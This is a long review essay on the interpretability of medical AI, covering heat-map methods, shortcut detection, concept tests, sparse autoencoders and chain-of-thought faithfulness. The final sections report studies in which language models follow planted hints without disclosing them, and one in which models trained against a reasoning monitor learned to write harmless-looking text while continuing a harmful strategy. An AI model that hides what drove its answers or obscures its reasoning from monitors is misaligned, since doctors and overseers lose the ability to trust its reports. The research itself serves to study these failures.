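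The researchers tested several possible cues. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and diagnoses gave no more than 0.61. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached only 0.65. Removing bone density information left the AUC for Black patients at about 0.95. The network still performed well when a filter removed so much of the broad shapes from an X-ray that a person could no longer make out any anatomy. In most cases it did almost as well with one ninth of the image as with all of it. Covering the areas that heat maps had marked as important reduced the AUC, but not below 0.67.

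Later work has narrowed down how the networks identify race but hasn't settled the question. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) cites studies in which the overall distribution of grey levels, without any anatomy, was enough to identify race, and in which the patient's position during the X-ray contributed a lot. *RadDiff* (2026) compared X-rays of White and Asian patients and concluded that race prediction depends largely on non-biological differences, such as how staff take the images. Standardising hospital procedures might not remove the effect, however, because Gichoya and colleagues had found that the networks could still identify race when all the images came from one hospital or one type of machine.

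The cue that networks use to predict race may also vary with the type of scan. For heart MRI, *An investigation into the causes of race bias* (2024) traced it mostly to fat under the skin and image artefacts, not to the heart itself. For heart ultrasound, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that networks could predict age and sex at other institutions, but not race. A developer who wanted to make sure that a diagnostic network did not use race would therefore not know what to remove from the images, though none of this proves that such networks do use it.

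### Whether accuracy has a price

Examples like these make it tempting to think that accuracy comes at the expense of understanding. Borra and colleagues call the trade-off between performance and transparency fundamental, and a short argument seems to support them. Let F be all the models a developer could use, let T be the transparent ones among them, and let L(f) be the average error that model f would make on future patients. Then

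min L(f) over F ≤ min L(f) over T

because every model in T is also in F. The best transparent model can't beat the best model of any kind.

This is true, but the "≤" allows the two to be equally good, and the argument doesn't establish how large any gap would be. It also compares the best possible models, which developers with limited records are unlikely to find. A flexible model can fit chance patterns in a few thousand patients' records and then do worse on new patients than a simpler model would.

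Rudin replies that for many datasets, a large number of different models have almost the same error, and the data can't show which is best. If that collection is large and varied enough, it will probably include a transparent model. A trade-off between accuracy and transparency therefore isn't inevitable, but a particular disease may have no good transparent model, or finding one may take too much work. Models with almost the same error also aren't interchangeable for individual patients, because two models that are each right about 90% of patients can disagree about as many as 20% of them.

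Grote, who is sympathetic to Rudin, concedes that her case for interpretable models is empirical, so a new kind of opaque model could overturn it for a given task. Only comparisons on medical data can show how much accuracy is lost by using an interpretable model.

### Pneumonia and asthma

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), by Rich Caruana and colleagues, describes the best-known comparison, which involves the pneumonia model in Lipton's example. In the 1990s, researchers in the United States compared ways to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. Neural networks did best, with an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression. But a third model, made of readable rules, had learned from the same records to predict a lower risk for patients with asthma, because those patients usually went straight to intensive care.

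The researchers decided not to use the neural networks on patients. They could probably have corrected the asthma problem, since they knew about it. They were more worried that the networks might have learned similar patterns that no readable rule had revealed.

Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a model that adds up a separate curve for each input and a small grid for each of a limited number of pairs:

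score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₂(x₁, x₂) + …

A doctor can look at every curve and grid in this model, and a single grid could represent the two-marker example. On the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, the model had an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees and is hard to read. In the transparent model, asthma, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain all lowered the predicted risk. A doctor who saw those terms could delete or redraw them before anyone used the model.

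The comparison did not include a modern deep network, so it can't show that transparent models lose no accuracy. On its second task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, the additive model tied with the best opaque one at an AUC of 0.78. It had almost 4,000 inputs, though, so a doctor could read any one of its curves but hardly the whole model.

The philosopher Alex John London, in a 2019 article on accuracy and explainability, objects to calling the asthma rule a mistake by the model. The model's task was to predict deaths among patients who received the usual care, and among those patients asthma was associated with a lower risk. People would be making the mistake if they used that prediction to decide who needs care, because that decision depends on what would happen to the same patients without that care.

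London is right about where the error lies, but the case still supports using readable models. An ordinary accuracy test couldn't have exposed the danger, because the test patients had received the same treatment and the asthma rule made the predictions more accurate. The researchers noticed the danger because they could read the rule. Whether accuracy should outrank explanation is a separate question that depends partly on how often the two conflict.

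### Records and images

With tables of patient data, such as ages, diagnoses and laboratory values, the choice between accuracy and explainability seems to arise less often than many people assume. Evangelia Christodoulou and colleagues (2019) reviewed 71 studies that compared logistic regression with machine-learning methods for clinical prediction. In the 145 comparisons at low risk of bias, the two had the same AUC on average. Machine learning performed better on average in the 137 comparisons at high risk of bias, so weak study design may explain much of its apparent advantage.

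More recent results are mixed. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (2025), by Sven Kruschel and colleagues, compared seven types of additive model with seven common machine-learning models on 20 tabular datasets, not all of them medical. After 68,500 runs, they concluded that there was no strict trade-off. But in the same year, Noah Hollmann and colleagues reported in *Nature* that TabPFN, a large network trained in advance on artificial tables, beat earlier methods by a wide margin on datasets of up to 10,000 rows. Their tests weren't specifically medical, but Grote warned that this kind of development could reopen the question.

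Opaque models have a clearer advantage with images than with laboratory values, because a single pixel means nothing by itself. Someone usually has to measure meaningful features in an image before a transparent model can use it. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues, 2026) reports that a regression on 42 retinal measurements, such as the angles of blood vessels and the colour around the optic disc, predicts sex correctly for 80.4% of people over 40. It compares this with 97% for deep learning, but that figure is Poplin and colleagues' AUC, not the share of patients classified correctly. Korot and colleagues' network classified 86.5% correctly, which suggests a gap closer to six points than seventeen. This comparison is also rough, because the two groups studied different people with different cameras.

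Some researchers try to avoid choosing between accuracy and explainability by building networks that are partly transparent. BagNets, which Grote discusses, score many small patches of an image separately and add up the results. A heat map of a BagNet is faithful because it shows the numbers that the model added. Grote reports that BagNets came close to leading networks on ImageNet. However, they can't use interactions between distant patches, since each patch contributes the same amount whatever the others contain. Even a faithful map may not show which features the model relies on. Delavari and colleagues describe a BagNet that predicted sex from retinal photographs. The optic disc mostly provided evidence for "male" and the central retina for "female", but the model's developers couldn't say which features in those areas made the difference.

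Prototype networks compare a new image with typical examples from training. Alina Barnett and colleagues built one in 2021 to judge whether lumps on mammograms were cancerous. Radiologists marked the edges of lumps on some of the training images, and the training procedure penalised the network for relying on other areas. For a new mammogram, the model highlights the part of the edge it used and shows similar edges from past cases, much as a radiologist might justify a diagnosis to a colleague. According to Grote, the model's AUC was about 0.84, against 0.91 for radiologists. He complains that nobody knows how an unrestricted network would have performed, so we can't tell from the study how much accuracy was lost by making the network transparent.

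Concept networks use medical findings as an intermediate step. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Pang Wei Koh and colleagues trained a network to grade arthritis from knee X-rays. It first estimated ten findings, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint, and then calculated the grade from those estimates alone. Its typical error was about 0.42 of a grade, slightly better than the 0.44 of an ordinary network. In a simulation where an expert corrected two findings per patient, the error fell to about 0.3. On photographs of birds, however, the same design identified species a few percentage points less accurately than an ordinary network.

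The intermediate step can also be less transparent than it looks. Anita Mahinpei and colleagues showed in 2021 that a network can use the exact values of its concept scores to pass along information that the concepts' names don't cover. A score of 0.62 rather than 0.58 for "bone spurs" might partly reflect something else in the image. The method also requires people to name the relevant findings before training starts, which they can do for an arthritic knee but not yet for telling a man's retina from a woman's.

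## Finding which parts of a model drive a decision

Networks that explain their outputs with prototypes or named findings must be designed to do so from the start. Most medical networks aren't, so researchers have to work out afterwards what drove an output. The older methods score parts of the input, such as pixels or laboratory values. Others examine components inside the network, which takes more work but comes closer to interpretability.

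### Gradient heat maps

The simplest heat map uses the same calculus as training. During training, a program calculates how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. For a gradient map, it leaves the weights alone and calculates how the output would change if each pixel changed slightly:

E(x) = ∂S/∂x

Here x is the image, S is the model's score for a disease, and E is a grid of slopes, one for each pixel. As Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) point out in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, the slopes of a linear model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ are w₁ and w₂. In a deep network, the slopes apply only to one image and to very small changes in its pixels.

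This can make an important pixel seem irrelevant. Suppose a score rises with the brightness of a patch until both reach 1, and then stays at 1 however bright the patch gets. At a brightness of 2 the slope is zero, although blacking out the patch would remove the whole score. A method called integrated gradients avoids this by averaging the slopes while the image fades in from a baseline:

E(x) = (x − x̄) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα

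The baseline x̄ is an image, often a black one, that represents the absence of features. α goes from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the real image). In the example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the fade and 0 for the second half, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying by the change in brightness, 2, gives 1, which is the whole score.

The choice of baseline matters for X-rays. Where a pixel matches the baseline, (x − x̄) is zero and so is the attribution. Air is dark on an X-ray, so with a black baseline the air around a collapsed lung would get almost no attribution, even if the network relied on it.

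Gradient methods show which pixels the score is sensitive to, but not what pattern those pixels form. Their maps are often too speckled for a person to learn much from.

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM produces the smooth, coloured blobs that appear in many medical imaging papers. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, took slopes with respect to a late layer of the network instead of the pixels. By that layer, the network has turned the image into a stack of small grids called feature maps. Each one records how strongly a learned pattern is present at each position. The method first gives each feature map a weight, then adds the maps together:

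αₖᶜ = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂yᶜ/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

Lᶜ = ReLU(Σₖ αₖᶜ Aᵏ)

- c is the condition in question, such as pneumonia, and yᶜ is its score before the last formula turns it into a probability.
- Aᵏ is feature map number k, and Aᵏᵢⱼ is its value in row i and column j.
- Z is the number of positions in the grid, so αₖᶜ is the average effect on the score of raising map k slightly.
- ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and Lᶜ is the finished heat map.

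For example, a network might have only two feature maps, with weights of 0.5 and −0.25. At a position where the maps have values of 4 and 2, the weighted sum is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, so the heat map is bright there. Where the values are 0 and 4, the sum is −1, which ReLU turns into 0.

The second position counted against pneumonia, but the heat map shows it as if it had no effect. Selvaraju and colleagues included the ReLU because, without it, the maps sometimes highlighted more than the object. But it also hides from a doctor which healthy-looking areas lowered the score.

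Because a heat map is a sum over k, it shows where the evidence was but not what the network found there. CheXNet has 1,024 feature maps just before its output, and adding them up keeps the position but discards which maps were active. The position is also rough, because the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used had 14 by 14 grids, so each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels of a 224-pixel image. Software then smooths the heat map, which makes it look more precise than it is.

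### Shapley values

For tables of patient data, the best-known attribution method borrows a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing winnings among the members of a team. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee adapted it to machine learning in 2017 under the name SHAP. The findings are the team and the predicted risk is what they share out:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

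The sum covers every set S of findings that leaves out finding i. There are n findings in total, |S| is the number in S, and v(S) is the predicted risk when only the findings in S are known. The first bracket is the fraction of all orderings of the findings in which exactly those in S come before i. The second bracket is the change in predicted risk when finding i is known in addition to those in S.

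Suppose a model predicts a risk of 0.10 when neither finding A nor finding B is known, 0.20 when only A is known, 0.14 when only B is known, and 0.40 when both are known. A adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0.26 if it comes after B. The average, 0.18, is A's Shapley value. B adds 0.04 if it comes first and 0.20 if it comes after A, so its Shapley value is 0.12. Together, the two values account for the whole 0.30 rise in predicted risk.

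These Shapley values don't show how much of the predicted risk comes from the interaction between the two findings. If their effects were separate, the predicted risk with both would be 0.24. The model predicts 0.40, and the Shapley formula splits the extra 0.16 evenly between them. A second model that predicts 0.28 with A alone, 0.22 with B alone and 0.40 with both has no interaction, yet A still receives 0.18 and B 0.12. If a doctor discards B as a laboratory error, the predicted risk falls to 0.20 in the first model but only to 0.28 in the second, so the doctor can't work out from the Shapley values how far it will fall.

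They do give an answer for the two blood markers in the previous section, where risk is high only when exactly one marker is raised. When both are raised, the risk is 5%, which is 15 percentage points below the average of 20%, and each marker is assigned −7.5 points. When only A is raised, the risk is 35%, and each marker is assigned +7.5 points, B's being for its normal level. Marker A is raised in both patients but has opposite values, so each answer applies to only one patient.

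Most models need a value for every input, so software fills in the unknown findings with values from other patients. If it draws each value independently, it can create impossible patients, such as a pregnant man. If it draws only from similar patients, a finding that the model does not use can get credit because it is correlated with one that the model uses. The amount of computation is a smaller problem. Twenty findings have 1,048,576 combinations, so programs usually approximate the result.

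### Testing the heat maps

For years, people judged heat maps mostly by whether they looked sensible. Adebayo and colleagues proposed a stricter test. They replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, one layer after another from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that reflects that learning should change.

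When the network could no longer recognise anything, plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed, but Guided Backprop maps stayed the same. Guided Backprop is a popular method that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without any training.

Integrated gradients gave a more confusing result. After randomisation, the pattern of positive and negative values had nothing in common with the original, but people could still see the photographed bird in the output because the formula multiplies by the image, whatever the network does.

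In another test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of them, so the networks learned nothing useful about new images. Guided Backprop still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if its shape had driven the answer. Integrated gradients also left the digit visible enough that an analyst could have mistaken the map for a real explanation.

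*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) supports part of this result. Every method it tested that leaves the slopes unmodified produced different maps when the model's weights were randomized. But passing this test proves little, because a method that turned the weights into meaningless speckles would also pass.

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, applied the test to chest X-rays. They compared eight methods on 10,675 images for collapsed lung and 14,863 for pneumonia. They randomised the weights and also measured how well each map located the disease that experts had marked. To score this, they treated each pixel as a yes-or-no prediction and calculated the area under the curve of precision against sensitivity, where 1 is perfect.

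| How the disease was located | Collapsed lung | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst heat map (smoothed integrated gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| The same average outline for every patient | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best heat map (XRAI, which scores whole regions) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| A network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

Only XRAI beat the average outline, which ignores the patient's X-ray, by a statistically significant margin, but XRAI failed the randomisation test on both datasets. On the pneumonia images, two smoothed methods located the disease better when applied to a network with random weights than to the trained one. Every method failed at least one of the tests.

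Arun and colleagues also trained the same network twice from different starting weights. For collapsed lung, the similarity between the two networks' heat maps, where 1 means identical, ranged from 0.18 to 0.64 depending on the method. Two networks trained to outline the collapsed lung scored 0.98. I don't count all of this difference against the heat maps, because two networks may reach the same accuracy by relying on different areas of the image.

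Guided Backprop, which had failed the original randomisation test, passed this one. The two teams used different pass marks. Arun and colleagues required randomisation to change a method's maps at least as much as the maps differ between two randomly chosen patients. Chest X-rays resemble each other, so this is probably a lenient standard for a method that mostly traces outlines. *Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022) cites work by Gal Yona and Daniel Greenfeld showing that the result of a randomisation test depends on the images and that nobody should rank methods by it alone.

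*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared heat maps from seven saliency methods with radiologists' outlines. Two radiologists drew reference outlines of ten conditions on the test X-rays, and a separate group outlined the same conditions to show how well people agree. The researchers measured overlap as the area two outlines share divided by the total area they cover together. They also recorded how often the brightest point of a heat map fell inside the reference outline.

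Grad-CAM was generally the best method, but in the preprint its average overlap with the reference was 26.6% below that of the second group of radiologists. Its brightest point hit the target 29.4% less often than the point a radiologist chose. The gap was largest for small, multiple or oddly shaped abnormalities. For consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, Grad-CAM overlapped with the reference better than the radiologists did.

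The model detected tubes, pacemakers and other devices with an AUC of 0.969, yet the map's overlap with the devices was only 0.163, and its brightest point lay on the device 36% of the time. The map's grid may be too coarse to follow a thin wire, or the model may have recognised devices from something nearby. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the map or the model is at fault.

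That uncertainty affects every comparison with experts' outlines. If a network detects collapsed lungs by the tube doctors insert to treat them, a faithful heat map should highlight the tube, and so overlap poorly with the experts' outline. A map that highlighted the lung would score well but misrepresent what the network used. Overlap therefore measures plausibility more than faithfulness.

More recent work has added methods and measurements but hasn't settled how to judge them. In *Generalizable and Explainable Deep Learning for Medical Image Computing*, Chaddad, Hu and colleagues (2025) note that no measure of an explanation's quality is widely accepted. They removed the pixels that five methods related to Grad-CAM marked as important and recorded how the model's confidence changed. For one type of brain tumour, the best method scored 0.12 and two others scored 0.09 and 0.08, differences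 too small to be decisive. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) still uses the 2018 randomisation test to check the maps of a new type of image network.

*Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* (2024) reports how well a chest X-ray model's prediction held up when the model received only the parts of the image that a heat map ranked highest. Grad-CAM scored 0.594, lower than the 0.683 for parts chosen at random. Because Grad-CAM's maps had looked more focused, the paper advises caution about the measure. That caution may be justified, but Adebayo and colleagues had found a map's appearance to be misleading evidence.

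A heat map can raise a suspicion about what a model relies on, but somebody has to check that suspicion by other means. Some medical reviews still express few doubts about heat maps. In *Multimodal artificial intelligence and machine learning in oncology*, Suresh, Parvathy and colleagues (2026) write that Grad-CAM and similar techniques let clinicians confirm that a finding rests on biologically important features, but the tests don't show that heat maps can confirm this.

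### Catching shortcuts

The best medical use of heat maps so far worked that way. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams reported networks that detected the disease on chest X-rays with very high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee suspected in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020) that the networks had learned shortcuts, meaning patterns that predict the answer in the training data but have nothing to do with the disease.

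The data made this likely, because the positive images came from a collection of 408 X-rays gathered from publications and websites, and the negative ones mostly from 112,120 X-rays taken at a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources would predict COVID-19 almost perfectly. DeGrave and colleagues trained networks in the same way and built another dataset from Spanish collections for comparison. The networks' AUCs were about 0.99 on new images from the sources used in training, but fell to 0.76 and 0.70 when each network was tested on the other dataset's images, about halfway to random guessing.

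Heat maps suggested why, sometimes highlighting the lungs but also the image edges, the diaphragm and the letters that technicians place on an X-ray to mark left or right. The style of these letters differed between the sources. The researchers also trained a generative network to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. It changed the haziness of the lungs, a real sign of disease, but also added and removed letters and altered the borders.

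The researchers then swapped the letters between a positive and a negative image and ran the network again. For the positive image, the output fell from 10.00 to 4.37 on the log-odds scale (z in the first section). That cut the predicted odds of COVID-19 by a factor of nearly 280, far more than swapping random patches of the same size did. The probability was still almost 99%, so the letters can't have been the only cue. Moving the shoulders in a negative image towards the top corners also raised the predicted odds, and shoulder position depends on how the patient stands.

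A hospital could have noticed the drop in accuracy without any explanation method, by testing the model on its own patients. DeGrave and colleagues argue that such tests aren't enough, because some shortcuts work in several hospitals. If more men than women have the disease at every hospital, a network that recognises sex will do better than chance at all of them without detecting any disease. They also found that a logistic regression and a simpler network lost as much accuracy on outside images, so the shortcuts weren't limited to very deep networks.

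Later work looked for shortcuts in the data rather than the model. In 2023, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* described networks that test whether sharpness or contrast alone can separate positive from negative images. Those features were enough in COVIDx, a popular public dataset that computer scientists had assembled, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. A clean result covers only the shortcuts tested, so a dataset could still contain others, such as letters or shoulders. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) introduced free software that screens X-ray collections for such problems before training.

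Heat maps work best when a shortcut is in a particular part of the image. They are much less useful for skin photographs, where the cue might be the colour of the whole picture. In *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers* (2023), DeGrave, Cai and colleagues therefore used a generative model to alter a photograph of a mole until the classifier's output shifted towards benign or malignant, while keeping the rest of the image as similar as possible. Dermatologists then compared the versions and described what had changed.

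The team audited five prominent classifiers that separate melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from lesions that resemble it. The classifiers relied partly on cues that dermatologists use, such as the pattern of pigment within the lesion, but also on the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph, which may depend on the camera or the lighting. This method comes closer than any heat map to showing what a classifier responded to. But it depends on dermatologists noticing and naming the change, and the generative model may alter several things at once.

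### Testing for a named concept

Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), introduced by Been Kim and colleagues in 2018, lets a researcher test for a chosen medical concept inside a network. For a network that grades diabetic eye disease, the concept might be microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the vessels of the retina. The researcher collects images that contain microaneurysms and random images for comparison, runs both sets through the network, and records the activations at a chosen layer. A linear classifier then separates the two sets of activations. The concept vector, v, is the direction from the random images towards those with microaneurysms.

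The next step measures whether moving in that direction raises the score for, say, severe disease:

D = ∇h(a) · v

Here, a is the list of numbers the layer computes for one image, h is the rest of the network up to the score, and ∇h(a) is the list of slopes. If the slopes are (2, −1) and v is (0.8, 0.6), then D is 1.6 − 0.6 = 1, so a little more of the concept would raise the score. The TCAV score is the share of images of severe disease for which D is positive. The researcher repeats the procedure with other random images and rejects the concept if its scores are no different from those of meaningless directions.

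Kim and colleagues scored concepts in a network that grades retinal disease and found a likely source of error. The network often graded mild disease as moderate, and a concept that doctors associate with moderate disease had a high score for the mild grade. A heat map of the same retina could have marked the vessels without showing which concept was involved.

The score counts only the direction of change, so a concept that raises the output in 90 of 100 images gets 0.9 whether its effect is tiny or dominates the decision. The vector may also capture more than the intended concept. If most of the example images with microaneurysms came from one camera, v would partly reflect that camera. Researchers also can't use TCAV to find a concept that nobody has thought of.

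### Finding features without naming them first

Sparse autoencoders reverse the order: a program finds the features first, and people name them afterwards. The autoencoder is a small separate network that learns to rewrite the activity of one layer as a combination of a few features from a long list. The basic version computes

f = ReLU(Wa + b)

â = Vf + d

and training reduces

‖a − â‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

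Here, a is the list of the layer's original numbers, f is the list of feature strengths, usually much longer than a, and â is the autoencoder's reconstruction of a. The autoencoder learns the weights W, V, b and d. The first part of the loss penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises the use of many features, and λ sets the strength of that penalty.

In the example of three chest X-ray findings stored in two numbers, a patient with a pacemaker and a rib fracture had the stored numbers (0.5, 0.87), and the simple check for each of these findings returned 0.5 instead of 1. An autoencoder with one feature per finding can reconstruct the stored numbers exactly with feature strengths of 1, 1 and 0. Strengths of 2, 2 and 1 would also work, because the three directions add up to zero, but the penalty favors the first set because it uses fewer features.

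The same penalty can make the autoencoder merge features that the network stores separately. If pacemakers and rib fractures often occurred together, a single feature for the pair would reconstruct (0.5, 0.87) at a strength of 1, with half the penalty of two separate features. The autoencoder might then learn "pacemaker with fracture" as one feature. Its features are therefore a useful description of the network's activity, but they may not match the features the network itself uses.

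In 2024, researchers at PathAI, a company that makes software for pathologists, trained an autoencoder on a network for microscope images of tissue. Individual features tracked the number of particular cells in an image, including immune cells such as plasma cells and lymphocytes. In 2025, *Mammo-SAE* applied the method to a network trained on mammograms and their reports. The features most active for lumps and suspicious calcium deposits were often active in the areas that experts had marked, but some of the features that influenced the network reflected confounding factors instead.

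A Microsoft team went further in the same year with MAIRA-2, a language model that drafts reports from chest X-rays. The team found features in the model for pacemakers, tubes, enlarged hearts, fluid around the lungs and changes since an earlier scan. It then strengthened or weakened individual features to see whether the report changed accordingly, with mixed success. Only an intervention like this can show whether the report depends on a feature, because a feature may be active whenever a pacemaker is visible and still have no influence on what the model writes.

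Circuit tracing, the method behind Lindsey and colleagues' preeclampsia diagram, links such features into a path from input to output. It shows how one feature led to another, which none of the other methods can do. But it treats the way the model passes information between words as fixed, so it does not explain why the model combined those particular words.

In 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues applied a version of the randomisation test to sparse autoencoders by training them on language models whose weights were random numbers. Automated ratings of how easily the features could be interpreted were similar for random and trained models. A list of features with sensible names is thus weak evidence that a model has learned anything, as sensible heat maps were in the 2018 test. The PathAI team guarded against this problem by looking for the same cell features in a network trained on ordinary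 photographs, and did not find them.

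## When a model reports its own reasoning

The methods in the previous section require extra calculations on a network, and the most informative ones also require access to its weights. A language model can write out reasons for its answers, which a doctor can read without special software. Researchers have tested many of these self-reports for faithfulness, or how well an explanation matches what the model computed, and the results depend heavily on the test.

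### Reasons before and after the answer

A language model outputs text one fragment at a time, and each fragment becomes part of the input for the next. Suppose q is a question about a patient, r is a passage of reasoning, and a is the answer. The model can produce r and a in either order:

q → r → a

q → a → r

When a model writes its reasoning before its answer, it computes the answer from both the question and the reasoning, so the reasoning can influence the answer. Researchers call this text a chain of thought. It often makes models more accurate, because a model can write down an intermediate result and use it in later steps. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a right triangle with short sides of 5 cm and 12 cm. The model works out that the third side is √(25 + 144) = 13 cm, then adds the three sides to get a perimeter of 30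 cm.

When a model gives its answer before its reasoning, the reasoning can't have caused the answer. It may still describe the cause correctly, as a doctor's notes may even when written after a consultation. But the model produces the reasoning as a likely continuation of text that already contains the answer. If a program replaced "pneumonia" with "heart failure" before the model continued, the model might well output a fluent case for heart failure.

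A chain of thought doesn't have to influence the answer either, because the model can still compute the answer directly from the question. In one example from Barez and colleagues, deleting the step "144 = 12 × 12" doesn't change a model's answer for the square root of 144. In another, a model states that a triangle's third side is 16 cm and later uses 13 cm without mentioning a correction. A reader who followed the written steps would get a perimeter of 33 cm, while the model gets 30 cm. One reason for these mismatches is that a network runs many calculations in parallel, as in the earlier addition example, and a single line of argument can leave most of them out.

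Barez and colleagues set four conditions for a faithful chain of thought. It should be possible to change the answer by changing a step. The answer should depend on the stated reasons, not others. The text should include every important cause, though not every internal calculation. The reasoning should also be valid, but they apply this condition less strictly because a model may accurately report bad reasoning.

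### Learning to write like a doctor

Image models can produce written reasons too, if developers connect an image network to a language model. Such a system might take a CT slice of the chest and output a likelihood of lung cancer and a paragraph about the findings. Developers can train it by collecting scans with doctors' written rationales and adjusting the weights until the model assigns those rationales a high probability. For each fragment the doctor wrote, the loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to it.

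This loss depends only on the text. Suppose two networks give the same high probability to "haziness in the right lower lobe suggests pneumonia", but one detects pneumonia from the haziness and the other from the style of the letters at the edge of the X-ray. Their losses on the sentence are the same, although it is faithful only to the first network's reasoning. Training on doctors' rationales therefore rewards plausibility. A network might still become faithful if it uses the same features to write about haziness and to make the diagnosis, but the loss doesn't measure this.

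Developers can also reward a model for chains of thought that end in correct answers. This favours text that helps the model reach the answer, which is closer to what a doctor wants, but the model can still leave out anything it can use without writing it down. Barez and colleagues cite an attempt to train for faithfulness more directly, by penalising inconsistencies. It worked only partly, and on complex problems the models often went back to giving plausible reasons that hadn't driven the answer.

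Medical researchers often rely on these texts anyway. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought, then checked the medical ones further, partly by hand. In 14 of the 35 medical papers, the central claims would fail if the chain of thought were unfaithful.

### Planting a hint

Researchers can check a model's self-report for omissions by introducing a cause they know about. They ask the model a question, ask it again with a hint such as "the answer is C", and look at cases where the answer changes to C. The hint very probably caused the change, so a complete account would mention it.

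Barez and colleagues describe an influential early study from 2023 in which Miles Turpin and colleagues rearranged the options in multiple-choice prompts so that the correct one was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position even when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks. The models' explanations never mentioned the position and instead gave detailed reasons for the wrong option, much as the shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's study explained their choice of stockings.

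In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested newer models that produce long chains of thought before answering. According to Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the planted answer about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In a different test, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, a model without the same training in reasoning. Training in reasoning seems to help, but the difference between DeepSeek-R1's two results suggests that the rate depends a lot on the hints and on how researchers count mentions.

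Lindsey and colleagues found a similar case by tracing a model's internal computation. They gave the model a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4, and it wrote out steps that reached 4 through an intermediate value of 0.8. The trace showed that the model had worked backwards from the hint and produced 0.8 because it would lead to 4.

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) ran the hint test on 100 questions from MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. They added a line naming a wrong option as the correct answer.

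| Model | Accuracy without a hint | Accuracy with a wrong hint | Chose the hinted option | Mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 92% | 27% | 74% | Almost never |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 86% | 17% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% | 15% | 85% | Almost never |

These models are trained to follow instructions, so it isn't very surprising that they followed an explicit hint. In a hospital, the hint might be a referral letter that already names a diagnosis. A doctor who wants an independent opinion would need to know that the model had adopted the letter's diagnosis, and couldn't tell this from a medical rationale that doesn't mention the letter. Claude mentioned the hint far more often than the other models, but it followed wrong hints about as often as they did.

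Afolabi and colleagues also tried a version of Turpin's position trick, but the models chose the favoured position only 1–2% of the time when the correct answer was elsewhere. Turpin's 2023 result therefore isn't a reliable guide to how newer models behave on medical questions, although explicit hints still affect them strongly.

Many reasoning models write a long "thinking" text and then a shorter answer, and a product may show users only the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint influenced one of 12 models with publicly available weights. In 55.4% of them, the model mentioned the hint in the thinking text but not in the answer. In another 11.8%, it mentioned the hint in neither. A doctor who could read only the answers would have seen no mention of the hint in about two thirds of the cases.

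Developers can't solve this just by penalising suspicious reasoning. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment in which the training reward included a monitor's verdict on the chain of thought. The models learned to write harmless-looking text while continuing the harmful strategy. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with GPT-6 Astra, then its newest model, reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

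Hint tests can make a model's explanation look more or less faithful than it is. A model may mention the hint but still omit or invent other reasons. If the hint only decided between two options that the model had good grounds to consider, an explanation that leaves it out may be true but incomplete. Barez and colleagues acknowledge work showing that these tests can overstate unfaithfulness.

### Editing the reasoning

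Researchers can also edit a model's chain of thought and see whether the answer changes. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* with 14 models on four sets of medical questions. They cut the reasoning short, deleted or reordered steps, swapped a decisive word or inserted a neutral sentence, then had the model continue from the edited text.

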